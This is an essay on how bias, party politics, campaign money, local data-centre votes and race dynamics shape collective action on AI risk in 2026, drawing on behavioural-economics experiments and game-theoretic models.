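But uneven scrutiny does not prove a motive. Suppose a study concludes that an AI system is dangerous. The study is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right half the time. Someone who already thought the system was 90% likely to be dangerous should now put the chance that the study was careful at 62%. Someone who thought it was 10% likely to be dangerous should put that chance at 26%. They should rate the same study differently even if neither prefers one conclusion to the other. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised this objection to many experiments on motivated reasoning.

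### Fitting the facts to the group

Dan Kahan, who defended public emotion against Sunstein, is better known for his work on identity-protective cognition, the tendency to fit factual beliefs to the position of one's group. He thinks this tendency serves the individual well. A farmer's opinion of AI risk has almost no effect on AI policy, but if he contradicts everyone at his church, he may lose friends. He is better off believing what they believe, even though it harms the country if everyone forms opinions this way.

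Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested the idea on more than 1,100 Americans in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. This means 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but most people concluded that the cream worked because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same kind of table about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns.

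People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the data favoured their side than when it favoured the other side. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points. Kahan argued that numerate people did the arithmetic only when they disliked their first impression of the data.

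Kahan's famous finding that more numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) failed to confirm it, and Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The evidence that party loyalty biases how people read evidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that numeracy makes this bias worse. If Kahan were right, teaching legislators statistics could deepen their disagreements over AI. The later studies suggest that it should do no harm, but they give no reason to expect it to bring legislators together.

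Some partisan answers are also insincere. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics shrank sharply when John Bullock and colleagues (2015) offered Americans small payments for answering correctly or admitting that they didn't know. Many had apparently been answering to support their party.

### Developers have motives too

Assigning people a role can quickly bias their judgement. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the file of a real traffic-accident case, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to negotiate a settlement and predict what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did, even though accurate predictions earned money. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when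 they learned their roles afterwards.

The participants held their roles for only an hour or so, while an AI developer may have held hers for years and have most of her savings in company shares. She is likely to show a similar bias when she reads an ambiguous safety test. The same remedy could apply here, with reviewers judging a set of test results before they learn which company's model produced them.

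Pessimists about AI can be biased too. A campaigner against AI would lose her job if the danger proved imaginary, and a company that markets itself as careful gains if customers think its rivals are reckless. Kahan's mechanism also applies inside laboratories, where a researcher in a group that prides itself on caution needs some courage to say that a risk is overblown.

### Bénabou's model of groupthink

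*Groupthink* (2013), by the economist Roland Bénabou, models when a whole organisation will ignore bad news that each member could see. People in the model get part of their happiness from looking forward to a good outcome, so bad news hurts before anything bad has happened. They can avoid the pain by ignoring the news, but then they carry on working as if all were well.

Denial spreads through a group when members' mistakes harm their colleagues. If a deluded colleague's work adds to a coming disaster, the truth becomes harder for the others to face, and each person who ignores it makes the rest more tempted to do the same. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". The truth is easier to face when a colleague's mistake helps everyone, as when she works hard on a mediocre product that still earns a little.

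A simplified version shows the mechanism. An engineer sees signs that the model her company is building is dangerous. If it is safe and everyone works on it, she will gain *G*. If it is dangerous and everyone works on it, she will lose *L*. Her own work accounts for a share *α* of the result and costs her *c* in effort. Let *s* be how much her feelings in the meantime matter to her, relative to the final outcome, and *x* the share of her colleagues who are in denial. By denying the danger herself, she gains:

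*sG* − *c* − *αL* + *s*(1 − *α*)*Lx*

The first term is the pleasure of months of hope. The formula then subtracts her effort and the harm that her own work adds. The last term is her escape from dread of what her colleagues are doing. If *G* and *L* are both 10, *c* is 1, and *α* and *s* are both 0.3, the total is −1 + 2.1*x*. Denial leaves her 1 worse off when none of her colleagues is in denial, so she faces the facts, and 1.1 better off when all of them are, so she joins them. The tipping point comes when just under half are in denial, so the same staff with the same evidence could end up either candid or deluded.

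In an ordinary company, someone could escape the danger by selling their shares and leaving. That would not help if the danger threatened everyone, so the model might apply to an entire industry or country. Bénabou also explains why organisations promise to protect dissenters and then turn on them. Before any bad news arrives, everybody benefits from a rule that lets people speak, but once most members are in denial, a warning mainly spoils their peace of mind.

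The model shows that contagious denial is possible, but not that it occurs at AI companies. Their staff may be optimistic because optimists applied for the jobs, or they may see the danger and keep quiet.

People's private decisions can show whether they are in denial about a risk or know about it and are keeping quiet. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) studied what mid-level managers in mortgage finance did with their own homes before the 2008 crisis. On average, the managers had not sold in time or been cautious about buying, which suggests that they believed in the housing market they were selling to others. A similar test for AI would be to check whether staff who call a model safe keep their own shares and savings tied to its success.

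That test cannot distinguish denial from an honest mistake. To do that, a researcher would need to see whether people avoid bad news. A company could offer its staff an unfavourable safety report and record who opens it. If Bénabou is right, people whose colleagues have dismissed the danger should be less likely to open it, and people who move to a more candid team should become more willing to. No published study appears to have done this at an AI company.

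The public record is mixed. Companies that pause training and call for slower development are not denying the danger outright, and OpenAI's employees objected strongly when its president, Greg Brockman, gave money to a campaign against regulation. This record would fit a narrower delusion, such as each company believing it is the careful one.

### Where the American parties stand

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Pew's 2026 figures are 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Concern among all adults barely changed between 2023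 and 2025, so Republicans must have become less concerned while Democrats became more concerned.

The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious explanation. Donald Trump has promoted AI and dismissed the warnings, and opinions of the industry have since divided by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

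Trust in regulation shows a similar pattern. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* describes the Democrats' greater doubt in February 2026 as a reversal. The shift may reflect party loyalty, but it may also be reasonable, because a Democrat who thinks Trump's officials will favour the industry has a reason to trust them less than she trusted their predecessors.

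Party division over AI is therefore growing, though slowly and from almost nothing. The 7-point gap is still less than half the size of the 2023 gap, which was in the opposite direction.

Politicians do not yet divide neatly by party either. Trump's ally Steve Bannon has called for federal action, as has Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence. Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the governorship of Florida in November 2026, endorsed state AI regulation after a group opposed to such laws spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

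If the parties do take opposite sides, voters will probably follow them. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed students a generous or a harsh welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Liberals backed even the harsh policy if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives backed even the generous one if they thought Republicans did. Both groups believed they were judging the policy on its merits.

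Left and right need not divide over AI as they do in America. In Britain, a Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a public institute to test advanced models. Labour kept the institute after winning power in 2024, but delayed the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models and courted data-centre investment. Leaders of both parties have supported publicly funded safety research while promoting the AI industry, though British voters may not follow the same pattern.

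### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

AI was not a decisive issue, though that makes it sound like one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue, and to a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of 11. More voters will call an issue a major factor than the most important one, because they can name several major factors. Exit polls also ask for reasons after people have voted, when someone who chose a Democrat out of habit can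 easily adopt one of the party's campaign themes as her reason.

The economy mattered more. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad or whose finances had worsened voted for Democrats. Voters also stayed loyal to their party when they disagreed with it over AI. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but they still voted mainly for Republicans. They need not have been reasoning badly, since a person can dislike her party's position on one issue and prefer its positions on many others.

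### The money, and why win rates mislead

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, opposed each other over AI regulation. NDTV Profit carries Bloomberg's report on their results, which was published when one of the networks, Leading the Future, still had two uncalled races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
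| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker's lower total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First reported its own figure, and Leading the Future also spent on at least one governor's race, so the totals probably cover different spending.

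Leading the Future's 85% win rate is very weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 40% chance. The expected number of winners is then 38 + 3.2, or about 41, even if the money had no effect. Suppose that Public First's 17 candidates each had an even chance without help. They would win 8.5 seats on average, so the group's money might have produced one or two of its 10 wins, or the difference might be luck. Public First could easily have changed more results than Leading the Future, despite its lower win rate.

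The real spending fits this suspicion. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law.

Bores lost his primary, even though Public First had spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future about $8 million against him. But the result was mixed for Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan notes. The defeat also stirred up supporters of regulation and OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million.

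A national swing against Republicans also makes the results harder to interpret. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. The largest general-election spending supported Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have hurt her, but the economy may have too.

The political economist Steven Levitt (1994) avoided some of these problems by comparing elections in which the same two candidates faced each other with different budgets. He found that spending made very little difference to the vote. Money may matter more after the election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) had an activist group request meetings with congressional offices, and randomly chose which offices were told that the attendees were donors. Those offices made senior staff available three to four times as often.

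Access is especially useful to a group that wants to block legislation. An AI law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then avoid or survive a presidential veto. Leading the Future can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages, while Public First has to win at all of them. Neither group can count on the candidates it backed, though. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal "guardrails".

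Knowing who pays can help voters who know little else. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated proposals to reform car insurance. Arthur Lupia (1994) found that poorly informed voters who knew which proposals the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed ones. This suggests that a crude shortcut can protect people from arguments they cannot follow. The shortcut worked because the industry's interest was obvious. But according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, the AI networks' advertisements largely avoided AI, and technology money funded both sides. A voter who rejected every candidate with AI backing would have rejected the strongest supporters of regulation along with its opponents.

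### Counting the data-centre votes

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, were the one part of the industry that many Americans could vote on directly. News reports gave different totals for these votes. The best count comes from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Its article *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 41 local measures on 3 November and reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* gives the same result, with all 41 measures counted.

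Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them. Some accounts wrongly say that voters approved 40 limits. Nine of these 40 votes were non-binding. Five of the approved measures were complete bans and 12 were partial bans. The exception to this pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for large developments.

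Six earlier votes in 2026 also went against data centres. By 13 November, 46 of 47 votes had gone against them, with four more due in December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Higher figures for election day seem to come from early tallies and broader definitions. Engadget counted 45 measures the morning after the vote, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's figure of 44 restrictive results. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) includes attempts to recall officials who had supported data centres.

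A score of 46 out of 47 exaggerates how united Americans are, because communities hold such votes mostly when a proposed data centre has angered the neighbours, and 21 of the 41 November measures were in Ohio. A national survey is a better guide. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by a group of survey researchers, reports that in August 65% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

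### Whether data centres stand in for AI

Attribute substitution means answering an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed the term in 2002. In one of their examples, researchers asked students how happy they were and then how many dates they had been on lately, and the answers were almost unrelated. When the researchers asked about dates first, the correlation rose to 0.66. Judging one's whole life is difficult, so these students apparently judged their love lives instead.

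It is harder still for voters to judge whether anyone can control advanced AI, but they can easily say whether they want a data centre at the end of their road. If they were answering the easy question in place of the hard one, the data-centre results would actually reflect their judgement of AI.

Their stated reasons suggest otherwise. When opponents in the August survey explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Ohioans told WVXU about electricity prices, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. The measures mostly address the same concerns. The most common type caps electricity demand, often at 25 megawatts, regardless of what the computers are used for. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20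 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

People who substitute one question for another don't know that they are doing it, however, so their explanations can't show whether they have. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who thought it would help were more open to them. The affect heuristic may make the noise seem louder and the bills higher to people who dislike AI. But resentment of a local building site could also lead people to dislike AI.

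Party differences are another reason to doubt that worry about AI explains most of the opposition to data centres. Democrats and Republicans are 24 points apart on data centres but only 7 points apart on concern about AI. The comparison is loose because the questions came from different surveys, but something else seems to be dividing people over data centres. It could be their views on the environment or their views of Trump, who said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should go without a data centre.

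On balance, most opponents seem to mean what they say about power, water and noise, and distrust of AI seems to add to their numbers. Researchers could get a firmer answer by describing the same building, with the same power demand, to two groups, and telling one that it will train AI models and the other that it will store bank records. If the second group opposed the building almost as much as the first, AI would have little to do with the opposition.

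Politicians may also be making this substitution. A senator who wants to know what the public would accept in a law on advanced AI has little evidence, so it is tempting to rely on the 40 results out of 41. Sanders has already cited the votes in calling for a national ban on data centres. But a resident of Trenton, Ohio, who voted to keep large data centres out of the city may have no opinion on whether a company should have to test its models before release, and her vote does not make a model trained in Texas or Malaysia safer.

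## Why widespread concern may not produce collective action

The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. By then, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and the head of Anthropic had asked for the means to slow it. Companies still released more capable models that autumn.

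People can agree on what they want and still fail to get it, because each would lose by acting alone. In a collective action problem, people's separate choices lead to a result they all like less than one they could have reached together.

### Two games that a race may resemble

Suppose two AI companies, or two countries, each choose whether to pace (develop AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up) or race. The table shows what one of them gets.

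| Its choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth less than pacing together because the lead does not make up for the added danger. If *p* is the probability that the rival will pace, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two companies that would both rather pace may still race because neither trusts the other enough. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will pace, racing is worth 2.6 and pacing 2.4, so both race and each gets 2. At 70%, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both pace and each gets 4, twice as much.

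If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival paces, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so a company should race even if it is certain that its rival will pace.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, racing is the better choice even for a company that trusts its rival to pace, but a penalty can change this. If a company that races expects to lose *f* in fines, pacing is better when *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival pacing, is above 2 − *f*. An expected penalty of 1.5 turns the dilemma back into an assurance game, in which pacing is better if the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to pace. An expected penalty above 2 makes pacing better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the fine has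 to be twice as large to produce the same expected penalty.

Repetition can have some of the same effect. Suppose each company paces until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so it should keep pacing if there is always more than a one-in-three chance of another round. AI companies may doubt that there will be another round, because the first to automate AI research might leave its rivals too far behind to retaliate.

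Companies can also disagree about which game they are playing. An executive who thinks racing could kill her family will value a lone lead at less than 4, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may value it at 5 or more. Fear of AI can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but frightened companies may still race if they don't trust each other.

### A model of cutting corners

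*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

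Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. However, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses

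*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. A larger *μ* raises it, because teams have less to gain by dropping precautions when skill largely decides the race.

The table applies the model's formulas to a race with *μ* = 2, in which the gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

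| Teams and enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the teams cannot negotiate, no government can punish them, and nobody can stop the race once it starts. The model is more useful for showing which changes matter. For example, halving enmity among five teams that know nothing about capabilities cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. Enmity comes largely from loyalty and resentment, so leaders who tell their staff or voters that a rival's success would be a catastrophe make disaster more likely, even if the technology stays the same.

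In the model, when all the teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival drops precautions to stay ahead. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a measure in late November of how its initial training had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using it to pace development. Such figures would help companies check whether everyone was keeping an agreement to slow down. Without an agreement, judging by the model, they could make a close race more dangerous. It would be safer to agree on limits first, or to give the figures to an inspector who does not pass them on.

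### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Some experiments on climate change test whether people will make sacrifices to avoid a common disaster. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever money they had left; otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

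Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. Giving nothing made sense at 10%, since a student who paid her fair share kept €20 while one who paid nothing could expect to keep €36. At 90%, a student who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep only €4, yet half the groups still failed, although they knew exactly how much they needed.

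Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups would contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster when they didn't know how much was needed. Some groups knew they needed 150 units in total, and most of these succeeded. Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and their cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be reduced cooperation much less.

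Suppose ten countries will each lose 30 if disaster strikes, and each unit of prevention costs 1. If they know that preventing it takes 150 units and the other nine have given 135, the last country can save itself 30 by paying 15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional unit in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 3 to the ten countries together, but only 0.3 to the country that pays 1 for it. Each country therefore gains by giving less, but if they all do so, they all end up worse off.

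In a later experiment (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, with a sharp change in between. Better knowledge of the threshold may therefore not help until it is quite precise.

Nobody knows even roughly how capable an AI system would have to be before its operators lost control of it, and some researchers doubt that such a point exists. On this evidence, a general warning that disaster lies somewhere ahead is unlikely to restrain companies, even if they all believe it.

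Other features of the experiments apply less well to AI. Participants were strangers risking small sums, whereas the leading AI companies are few and know each other, which should make agreement easier. But a generous participant could make up for a stingy one by paying more, while a cautious company will not undo the damage if a rival builds an uncontrollable system.

Companies could agree on a limit that they can measure, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and treat it as the threshold. They would then know what counts as breaking the agreement, but they would not have the same reason to comply as with a known threshold, because a company that went slightly over the limit would not expect disaster to follow. In the experiment with the uncertain threshold, groups agreed on targets before they played and then missed them. An agreed limit therefore needs a penalty that deters companies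 as the certainty of disaster would at a known threshold.

### Waiting for other people

Many people will make a sacrifice if others do, which economists call conditional cooperation. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would give to a group project, depending on the average amount the other members gave. About half would give more if the others gave more, and about 30% would give nothing in any case.

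Conditional cooperation is fragile because conditional cooperators tend to give slightly less than they expect others to give. If every member gives 90% of what the others gave in the last round, contributions fall by more than half in seven rounds, even if nobody intends to exploit anyone. AI companies could undo a slowdown in the same way, each trimming its safety work a little because it thinks a rival has.

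Conditional cooperators also have to guess what others are willing to do, and they can guess badly. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but people thought only 43% of their compatriots would. This is an example of what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, a shared misjudgement of what others privately think.

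Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

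The same method could show whether AI developers misjudge each other. A researcher would ask staff at each company whether they would support slowing down if their rivals did, and what share of their rivals' staff they think would say yes. If most support it but expect others not to, publishing the answers might be enough to start a slowdown, provided the companies are in an assurance game. If staff judged their rivals' support correctly or overestimated it, publishing the answers could do harm.

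Anger can also sustain cooperation. Fehr and Gächter (2002) let group members pay to fine others who had contributed too little. Many did so, although they gained nothing by it and would never meet the same people again, and contributions rose. Perfectly selfish people would have kept their money, and cooperation would have broken down. Engineers in the AI industry could impose a similar penalty by refusing to work for a company that broke a promise to slow down, even if no law punished the company.

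### Why suspicion tends to win

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon reviewed the known biases that bear on conflict and concluded that they all favoured hawks, the advisers who distrust a rival and recommend confrontation. People attribute a rival's threatening acts to hostility but their own to the pressure they are under. They overestimate their chance of winning. They will risk a large loss to avoid a smaller certain one, and they value a concession less because the other side offered it. In one experiment, Jewish Israelis judged an actual Israeli peace proposal more harshly when they thought Palestinians had written it.

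A modest bias toward suspicion could decide an assurance game. If the true chance that a rival will pace is 75% and suspicion lowers an adviser's estimate to 60%, she will recommend racing. She may never discover her mistake, because if her country races, the rival has good reason to race too, which will make her seem to have been right.

The list of biases is open to challenge because other biases favour the doves. People prefer to leave things as they are, and they often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow. Wishful thinking can also make a dishonest rival seem sincere. Nobody has weighed all these biases against each other in real decisions about AI. Kahneman and Renshon accepted that hawks are sometimes right, and a country that slows its AI development while its rival secretly races gets the worst result in either game.

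Public opinion offers some support both for racing to develop AI and for slowing down. In the September CBS News poll, most Americans wanted their country to develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of the same week, 73% of 1,277 adults said that developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite.

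These answers are compatible. Someone who wants both countries to slow down, and wants America to stay ahead if they do, can agree with the majority in both polls. The forced-choice question shows that most Americans would put safety first if they could not have both, but it did not explain what giving up the lead would mean or mention China. Neither poll asked whether the United States should slow down if China did not. A president would need an answer to that question most, and until pollsters ask it, both hawks and doves can claim public support.

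### The employees' letter

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies describe the problem in almost the same terms as the games. They argue that each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

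*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July and soon had 1,171. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Even a thousand worried engineers may stay silent if each thinks she is the only one, because she then has little reason to speak.

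The letter was therefore a sensible remedy for pluralistic ignorance, but it is weaker evidence of what companies will do. Signing required little of people, and they asked for the option to slow down, which people can support while disagreeing about whether anyone should use it. Only a few senior signatories decide when their companies train new models.

In early December the government had not supplied what they asked for. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force was working on a report about AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the report was due 120 days after he announced the task force on 4 October, which would be early February 2027. Neither the White House accord nor the talks with China gives anyone a way to slow development.

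### Amodei's essays and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

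Antitrust law is one obstacle to such cooperation. It exists to stop companies from restricting supply, so competitors who agree to hold back their products can break it. By November, lawyers were publishing advice on the subject, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). A law that required every company to slow down would remove both the antitrust risk and the temptation to cheat.

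Amodei asked for such a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants regulators to be able to block training or release when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he did not specify the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

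Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days.

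Either game would lead us to expect the difference between 14 days and 60, because a company loses much less from a long wait if its rivals have to wait too. A company that wanted credit for caution without losing much might make the same choice. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would have to know how much the company lost from the delay and whether the delay took place.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that they can know neither. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original timetable, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The company kept releasing products, and it told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, about a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This risk is some evidence that the delay was real, but much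 weaker evidence than an inspector's report. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would partly answer the objection, if the evaluators were free to publish what they found.

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top". It aims to stay near the front and show that responsible practices are possible, so that competition pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and that those companies usually then took more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but points out that Anthropic's speed also pushes its rivals to go faster. Whether the strategy helps depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

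Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay arguing for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The heads of two rival companies had endorsed restraint on the same day, as cooperation in an assurance game requires. In early December, however, their companies had no agreement with each other, and no pacing law bound them. Anthropic described its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

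### The White House accord

The accord that Trump announced on 29 September is one page long. It calls for companies to monitor what their models can do, prevent the models from hacking other systems, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee it all. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

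Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a standard that suit it.

On 3 December the signatories met officials to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

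Even if every company meets every deadline, the accord will not limit how fast any of them develops AI, so a company that races loses nothing under it. The accord could increase trust if audits showed each company that the others were taking precautions. But each company's auditors report to its own board committee, so rivals will learn little unless the companies publish the results. Publishing a short statement of whether each control passed would help, and it would reveal much less about a company's capabilities than the training figures OpenAI proposed to share.

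### The talks between the United States and China

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin a dialogue between their governments on AI, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September they agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

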